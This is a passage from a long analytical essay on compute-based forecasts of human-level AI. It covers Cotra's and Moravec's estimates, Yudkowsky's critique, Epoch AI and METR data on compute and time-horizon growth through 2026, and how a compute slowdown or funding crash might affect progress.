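4. Give each estimate a probability, then work out when falling chip prices, better methods and bigger budgets will make that much training affordable.

The compute needed for training depends heavily on the time per example. A network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train if each example lasts a second, and nearly 10³⁵ if each lasts a day. Cotra thought there was about an even chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020.

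GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, about 38 doublings short of 10³⁵. If cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets each contribute one doubling every two and a half years, those doublings take 32 years, which gives 2052. Cotra's own model used more complicated growth rates but had a similar median, around 2050. But training compute alone grew about 3,000-fold by 2026. If it keeps growing at its recent pace of fivefold a year, and methods improve as slowly as assumed above, the largest runs would be equivalent to 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2035. That assumes companies can keep increasing their budgets so fast.

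### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky attacked this kind of forecast through an invented conversation with Moravec and others. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. Forecasters can chart the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and he thought people knew almost nothing about the third.

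He also thought the brain was a poor guide to how much compute a mind needs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to use enormous numbers of them in parallel, whereas a computer can perform a billion steps in a row each second. He estimated that the brain's energy efficiency was half a million times below the physical limit for its temperature. He concluded that an engineer who really understood intelligence could build a mind that used less computation than a brain.

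Chess supports his argument, since Stockfish 8 needed about 1/44,000 of Deep Blue's compute to reach Kasparov's rating. But the argument shows only that a mind could need less compute than the brain, not when anyone will learn to build one that efficient. Until then, the brain may still be a reasonable guide to how much compute a cruder method needs.

Shulman replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had made a straw man of Moravec. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so a forecaster should pay most attention to compute, without ignoring labour and time. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers can keep improving methods. She asked whether any amount of compute would let image classifiers from before deep learning match modern ones.

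Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile the two. More compute improves each method only up to a point, and new methods mainly raise that point, so performance can keep rising with compute. On this view, Moravec could be right about the overall pace even though no single method would have been enough. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different methods. Charlie Steiner thought better software might change the compute required by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

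Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, used chess to show that whether hardware or software mattered more depends on how progress is measured. He compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software could have won that tournament with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have made the winning performance far more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware mattered more for matching the 1995 result. But software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because nobody could have done that just by running the old program on more hardware.

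### Did Moravec predict 2010?

Yudkowsky's dialogue opens with Moravec saying that *Mind Children* predicts human-level AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, repeated the date in his essay on the dispute, as the wiki page *Hans Moravec* shows. If Moravec had made this prediction, it would be a good example of a failed forecast based on brain-equivalent compute.

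The book gives several dates, and 2010 is a date for hardware. Moravec thought a humanlike machine needed ten trillion operations a second. If the trend continued, he wrote, that speed would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. The relevant section's heading, "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", points to 2028. Kirkus Reviews quotes the opening sentence, in which he expects robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

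In the 1998 interview he said that his chart in *Mind Children* showed enough computing power for practical human-level AI arriving in 2030, and that he had moved the date to about 2025 in his new book. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

| Where | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* | Brain-equivalent compute in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
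| *Mind Children* | Human equivalence, according to the section heading | About 2028 |
| *Mind Children* | Brain-equivalent compute in a $1,000 computer | By 2030 |
| *Mind Children* | Robots with human intelligence common | By 2038 |
| 1998 interview | Humanlike robots | In 30 to 40 years, or sooner |
| *Rise of the Robots* | Robot brains start to rival human intelligence | By 2050 |

Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that Moravec might have revised a bad forecast between 1988 and 1998. Christiano called this uncharitable and thought Moravec had meant something between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo checked the 1988 book and found the forty-year figure for hardware and a passage in which Moravec seemed to predict that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, but no earlier or more precise forecast. The 2028 and 2030 dates were already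 in that book, so a revision in the 1990s can't explain them.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that anyone who thinks compute is what matters *ought* to expect human-level AI as soon as a big enough supercomputer exists. But Moravec tied progress to the computers ordinary researchers could afford, and expected development to start in earnest only once they had them. His earlier work gives critics a better example of a failed forecast. In the 1970s he thought the hardware gap could close in about ten years. That forecast depended on funding that never came, but he was much too hopeful about getting it.

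### The forecasts in 2026

The compute-centric dates look much better now than they did in 2010. AI models can now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, and in November 2026 one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, publishes a lecture he gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October, and writes that the early stages of the singularity are evidently under way. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and admits he is helping to cause the events he describes, but if he is right, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was a good forecast.

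In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) treats Moravec as vindicated and calls his hardware forecast remarkably accurate. Gwern also asks whether Moravec would still base an estimate on the retina, or would now use training compute or data. This is a good question because companies with huge budgets produced the recent advances, while Moravec's dates assumed cheap computers. Moravec's forecast for robots remains open until 2038, and robots are well behind language models.

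Yudkowsky's picture from 2008 fits the last few years badly. Progress came through many public releases, each more capable than the last, and the leading models needed enormous numbers of chips. No project jumped from below human ability to far above it in weeks. Hanson correctly expected several competitors to stay close together and copy each other's improvements, but he was wrong about Cyc and wrong to expect emulations first, since nobody is close to copying a human brain. His belief that knowledge matters more than architecture has held up better, although the knowledge came from the web rather than from people writing down rules.

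Yudkowsky's 2021 objection has held up better than his 2008 forecast. The largest models now use about a thousand times the compute of Cotra's lowest estimate and a hundred-millionth of the 10³⁵ FLOP that she thought had an even chance of being enough. They can solve mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for over a century, yet still can't do everything a person can, so neither number marked a clear threshold. Estimates that run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP are compatible with almost any history, so the appearance of powerful AI within that range supports them only mildly.

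Reasoning models exposed a small hardware overhang. Laboratories already had the chips in 2024, and a new way of using them was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Progress then sped up gradually, over months and years. A regulator counting chips that summer would have known how much compute the laboratories had, but could not have known that it was about to become much more useful.

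## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

If results follow computing power, as Moravec claimed, AI should improve more slowly once compute grows more slowly. But people use "slowdown" for three different things. Compute can keep growing at a lower rate, it can stop growing and leave laboratories with the chips they have, or laboratories can lose compute they already use, for example because a government restricts it.

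### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI tracks several measures of AI compute, and they grow at different rates.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Installed capacity of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
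| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About fourfold | 6 months |
| Training compute of the leading language models, since 2020 | Fivefold | 5 months |

Growth in sales of AI computing capacity has already slowed. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that sales grew roughly sixfold during a surge in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

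Installed computing capacity, the subject of Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, can't grow faster than chip sales for long. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* already puts one recent year's growth in capacity at 2.6-fold.

The figure for training runs is the least certain for recent years, because companies have disclosed little since early 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI could estimate by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

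Training runs have grown faster than the world's total AI compute partly because the leading companies took a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

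### What could slow it

Money is the most obvious limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to borrow or use savings. If chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the industry would have to increase its spending 2.7-fold each year to quadruple compute annually. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 would reach about $19 trillion in 2030.

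The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* calculates how fast computing power would grow once training budgets stop rising. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, while their cost grew about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay describes as impossible without a huge commercial success. With a fixed budget, computing power would grow only as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years, or 19 at Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold a year.

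Total computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed level. When the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If spending then stayed level and chips kept improving 49% a year, the total would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. It would stop growing only if spending fell a long way or something blocked the supply of chips.

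Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated these waits:

| Investment in compute | What a laboratory waits for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | Six months |
| About $3 billion | A data centre | One to two years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and its power plant | Two to three years |
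| About $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | Two years |
| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | Four to five years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. The delays accumulate because investors want to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would postpone the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

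The slowdown has not yet appeared at the leading companies. The calculation assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Power shortages have not yet stopped construction, although AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. But the longest waits in the table are for chip factories, and the industry has not yet needed to build at the scale where those waits apply.

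Laboratories can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. A longer run with a fixed end date must start earlier, so it uses older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, a run of *L* years achieves the most when *L* = 1/ln *g*. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year and methods threefold, the best length is eight months. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes three and a half months for recent runs, so their length could double about once more. If slower progress reduced *g* to 2, the best length would be 17 months, so longer runs would soften a slowdown, but only once.

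Training also competes for chips with serving customers, though customers' payments fund new chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for the text that models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### A model that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR measures horizons mostly on software tasks, and in its first data set the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

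The theory has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

In the second, efficiency improves as researchers use experimental compute *E* to test ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*.

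Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. With these equations, that can only happen if *F* is a power law, in which *Y* is proportional to (*AC*)^γ. If training and experimental compute also grow in step, the result is simple:

growth rate of *Y* = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. Each doubling of compute therefore yields about 0.9 doublings of the time horizon. Slightly less than half of that gain comes from better methods, which also depend on compute, so slower compute growth reduces both the direct gain from compute and the gain from better methods.

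If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would double once a year instead of twice, and the time horizon would take 14 months to double instead of seven. Over three years, the horizon would grow sixfold instead of 35-fold.

Under the same equations, if training and experimental compute stopped growing, the growth of the time horizon would immediately fall by roughly half, since larger training runs had supplied about half of it. The other half would fade as researchers used up the ideas they could test with a fixed number of chips. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of progress in methods would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding both compute and staff. At that point, the horizon would be doubling about every 29 months.

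Withdrawing compute would make future models worse than they would have been, though existing models and the knowledge of how to train them would remain. With γ at 0.45, a laboratory that lost 90% of its training compute but kept its methods would produce a model with about a third of the time horizon it would otherwise have had.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes deliberately limiting the compute used to make AI models more capable. From January 2027, companies would use no more than 15% of their compute for this and the rest for customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That is plausible because their example company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, so the cap would cut that compute about fourfold. A laboratory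 whose compute quadruples annually would take a year to regain that amount.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

According to the formula, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which contains models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods. For Llama they had direct but less careful measurements on METR's tasks, and they also estimated horizons from scores on other tests.

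One common slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test. Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters varied within the family. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

This is decent support for a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from two families made at about the same time. The trend also levelled off slightly at the top. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97%, and the choice between the line and the curve matters a great deal for forecasts.

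Those forecasts use OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

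The delays are longer with diminishing returns. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late, compared with two years late under the straight-line projection. The delays would also grow if some improvements in method give their full benefit only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

### Time horizons in 2026

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These results come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. In May, METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its older tasks could not give reliable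 measurements above 16 hours.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. A horizon of 40 hours arrived in the autumn of 2026, but at one doubling every seven months it would have arrived in early 2028.

The forecast of 2033 for one-month tasks therefore looks several years too late. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so going from one-week to one-month tasks would take two more doublings. That would take seven months at the current pace and 14 months at half that pace.

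The exact length of METR's time horizons is much less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people need for each task changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The long tasks are a weak point because, as of an update at the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

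The faster pace also fits the model poorly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020, yet the time horizon now doubles almost twice as fast as before. If growth in the horizon were strictly proportional to growth in compute, the doubling would not have sped up.

A possible explanation is that laboratories moved compute into reinforcement learning, which had previously received very little. The online post *METR Time Horizons* argued this in early 2026 and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute. The pace had not dropped by November 2026.

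The measure may explain some of the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This undermines the assumption of a single power law. The best models passed through the easier range after early 2024, which probably made progress then look faster than it was. This effect can't explain the later growth from a few hours to a week.

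### AI researchers in place of chips

The model's most doubtful assumption is that only compute limits research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, giving labour about twice the weight of experimental compute. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

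AI could change that by doing the research. Using the appendix's figures, research labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year to make up for compute growth slowing from fourfold to twofold. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow about 28-fold a year. No company can hire people that fast, but it might be able to add enough AI systems to do the research.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were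 confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies for the researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons in steps:

1. Better methods are only one of two sources of progress, the other being training compute. To double overall progress while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast.
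2. Research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. That roughly agrees with Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain.

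The underlying measurement is uncertain too. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that nothing visible would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check METR's reasons for it.

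METR's own tests of judgement suggest the opposite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and a program can't check the choice of a research direction in that way. An AI that writes and runs experiments quickly is still valuable, but it saves the least labour in deciding which experiments should get scarce compute.

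AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while the capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year measured. Better methods can get more work from a fixed supply of chips, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen at least ninefold a year. To run more agents than those gains allow, a laboratory with no new chips would have to take chips from experiments, training or customers.

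Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute. Figures in their appendix suggest that, with a fixed number of chips, each doubling in the efficiency of methods would have to yield about three times as much research labour to keep progress from slowing as ideas got harder to find. Doubling efficiency might let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each would also have to be about one and a half times as productive. That requirement isn't absurd, but nobody has measured whether current systems meet it.

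The calculation also assumes that labour can replace experiments without limit, which is hard to believe. In the 1970s Moravec had more ideas than he could test, and ten more researchers sharing his computer would only have made him wait longer. No leading laboratory has tried to speed up research with AI while its compute stayed fixed. Anthropic's progress sped up in a year when it was adding chips very quickly, and it reportedly doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters of 2026.

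## What past AI winters can predict about a compute slowdown

The nearest thing to a record of AI research on fixed compute is the period from 1960 to 1990, when a typical project had about 1 MIPS throughout. An argument that slower compute growth will bring another stall can start from there:

1. AI researchers' machines stopped getting stronger for thirty years, and AI stalled.
2. The flat machines caused the stall.
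3. Today's AI depends on ever stronger machines.
4. Compute will soon grow more slowly, so AI will stall again.

The first step is roughly true, though some laboratories' machines got somewhat faster. The later steps are weaker. Even if every step held, the result would be a stall rather than an AI winter, which also requires sponsors to stop funding research.

### Thirty years of flat compute as a natural experiment

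An ideal experiment would stop a random half of AI laboratories from buying faster computers. History is a poor substitute, but we can compare fields, some of which did much better than others on the same machines.

| Field | New methods, 1960 to 1990 | What worked by about 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rules taken from interviews with specialists | XCON processed a large company's orders |
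| Probabilistic reasoning | Networks that show which facts influence which | Small diagnostic programs |
| Planning | Plans that leave the order of steps open | Modest plans in simplified worlds |
| Neural networks | Backpropagation, convolutional networks | A reader of handwritten postcodes |
| Vision | Edge detection, motion tracking | Simple inspection and tracking |
| Speech | Statistical models of sounds and words | Limited vocabularies or restricted ways of speaking |
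| Robotics | Mapping from cameras and other sensors | Slow, unreliable navigation indoors |

In the first three fields, a good idea could make the calculation small enough for a slow machine. If checking one rule takes 1,000 instructions, a 1 MIPS computer can check all 480 of XCON's original rules in about half a second. A program that reasons about 30 yes-or-no facts, such as diseases and symptoms, needs about a billion probabilities if it stores one for every combination. The networks that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s record only the direct influences on each fact, and need just 240 probabilities if each fact has at most three. Ten steps that don't affect one another can go in 3.6 million orders, and planning programs avoided comparing them by leaving the order open.

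Nobody found a comparable shortcut for seeing and hearing, where a program has to process a lot of raw data before it can tell which parts matter. Vision researchers did have good ideas. Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade published a method for tracking motion in 1981 and John Canny published an edge detector in 1986, and programmers still use both. But, as Moravec's account predicts, these ideas were not enough to produce a program that could recognise ordinary objects.

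The missing-data explanation predicts the same pattern. A specialist could dictate 480 rules to an interviewer, but nobody could describe how a chair looks from every angle. The fields that did badly were short of both compute and examples, so comparing them with the successful fields can't separate the effects of the two shortages. Researchers also chose problems that suited their machines, which makes the successes less surprising.

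Chess is the best available control because its programmers could borrow the fastest machines. According to Moravec, the best program's rating rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that programs could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 80 rating points per doubling. He also credits a handful of good ideas, better scoring of positions and stored openings and endings, so speed doesn't account for the whole gain, and chess only partly supports the second step of the argument.

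Researchers also kept inventing methods during the thirty years when compute was flat, and several of the most important, such as convolutional networks, were of little use until machines improved. A long plateau today would probably have the same effect. Laboratories would favour ideas that save compute, and ideas that work only at a larger scale would look like failures. Tests of the best models would then understate how much researchers had learned, and AI could advance unusually fast once compute grew again.

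### Slower growth from a high level

The fourth step treats slower growth as no growth. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, even a frozen budget would buy 54 times as much compute after ten years. An AI project of the 1970s could not expect such growth, because its budget was shrinking about as fast as computers got cheaper.

Early AI also stalled at a level where it could do little that anyone would pay for. If laboratories stopped adding chips tomorrow, they would still have models that can finish a week's software work or help prove a famous theorem. They could keep improving their training data and methods for some time, and customers would still be learning how to use the existing models.

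Past AI winters are too few to give a useful rate. Two in the seventy years since 1956 is an average of one every 35 years. If winters were random events with a constant chance each year, the 95% confidence interval for that average would run from one every ten years to one every 290. The count is also uncertain, since Haigh denies that the first winter happened, and someone else might add the collapse of machine translation in 1966. The winters also did not coincide with the plateau, since the second continued for years after the plateau ended.

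Today's AI is more vulnerable to a loss of funding than early AI was. Epoch AI's figures imply that about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, has come from higher spending rather than better chips. A loss of funding would therefore slow compute growth almost at once, even if chips kept improving.

Moravec partly expected this. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he suggested that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power and speed up the work "somewhat". Companies have since done so on a scale far beyond his forecasts, and their finances now affect the pace of progress more than a university laboratory's ever did.

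### Customers, debts and commitments

In 1985 companies around the world spent a little over $1 billion on AI. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Large cloud companies also report strong demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Paying customers lower the risk of a winter because they can judge an AI system by whether it is useful to them now, whereas the Pentagon officials of the 1970s were paying mostly for future results.

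But the companies have spent as though revenue will keep growing very fast. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company would take in that much in under two years if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third, or in a little over three years if revenue doubled every year. The payments are due over many years, and Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Still, revenue also has to cover the company's other expenses, so a slowdown could leave it in trouble even if revenue kept growing quickly.

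The same problem exists across the industry. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Such forecasts are rough, and good infrastructure can keep earning after 2030, but chips lose value quickly. At the recent rate of improvement, a new chip offers about seven times as much performance per dollar as one bought five years earlier.

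Until recently the largest companies paid for all this from their own profits. By June 2026 they had begun to raise money from investors. Veiga (2026) reports in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* that Alphabet was selling $80 billion of shares and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after it has paid for its operations and investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, puts the technology companies' AI commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets at more than $4 trillion.

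Even the revenue figures are hard to interpret. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing obscures how much demand is real. Nvidia, for example, has invested in companies that buy its chips. Purchases funded this way count as sales, but they will not last if the investor stops supplying the money.

### How a slowdown in progress could become a winter

OpenAI's recent trouble shows how a disappointing model can make money scarce. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped. Insiders blamed the weak debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and said customers had not increased their spending. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter and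 was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also connects the flat revenue to GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

This is one company, and its customers could go to a rival with a better model. If every laboratory slowed down at once, customers would have nowhere better to go, and revenue from existing products might hold up for a while. But prices would probably fall. Leading laboratories can charge more because their models are ahead, and competitors would catch up if the leaders stopped improving. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, and Mills reports that some companies are saving money by switching to models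 with downloadable weights. Lisp machine makers similarly lost their customers to cheaper workstations.

If revenue fell short of lenders' expectations, they would be the next to react, charging higher interest or refusing to lend, and builders would cancel data centres. Laboratories would then have less compute for training, which would slow progress further. Lending had already tightened in 2026 without any slowdown in AI. According to Mills, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September. Investors in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were demanding yields above 15% on its debt.

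Small companies would suffer first. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, the investor David Cahn (2026) points out that software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff. AI startups have few staff and spend almost everything on chips, so they can't save money without giving up the product. He expects many to raise money on bad terms or go bankrupt.

Politics can also reverse this sequence, so that compute growth slows before any disappointment with the models. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes a sell-off on 5 November, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made investors worry about limits on data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028.

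Share prices fell further later in the month. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the Nasdaq lost 10% in a week, although Nvidia had just announced that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. High interest rates and the temporary departure of Nvidia's chief executive contributed to the fall. Cahn thought AI's abilities were improving sharply while the market crashed. He invests in AI companies and relies partly on demonstrations, but METR's measurements also indicate that progress had not slowed. So investors can lose confidence in AI while it is progressing rapidly, and a winter could begin even if progress has not stalled.

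A compute slowdown had not begun by early December. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made a record capital investment of more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft did lower its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but this was because suppliers delivered capacity late.

A crash would not necessarily destroy what the boom had built. Croucher compares AI with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when many network builders went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with the networks. Laboratories that survived an AI crash might likewise get chips cheaply, but they would have to buy them before they became obsolete. Obsolescence is less of a problem for optical cable.

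### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1984, Schank warned that disappointment with AI would lead to funding cuts, and he was largely right. Vapnik bet against big neural networks in 1995 and lost. Few people were using them in 2005, but the approach survived and took over the field after 2012.

The clearest modern forecast concerned compute itself. In 2022 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published a report on how long computing power could go on driving AI. It concluded that the recent growth rate "cannot be sustained for long" and that the slowdown might already have begun. CSET gave three reasons:

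- Training was expensive.
- The supply of AI chips was limited.
- Very large models caused traffic jams among the many processors that trained them.

It considered it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace.

Whether compute growth has slowed since 2020 depends on which estimate of the earlier pace one uses. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the famous network of 2012. That is about 5.3-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI finds fivefold annual growth since 2020, so the pace hardly changed. But OpenAI researchers had estimated in 2018 that compute for the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the runs of 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 700 times what they actually use. CSET's prediction of a slowdown was therefore right if measured against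 OpenAI's estimate, but wrong if measured against the slower rate that CSET's own figures imply.

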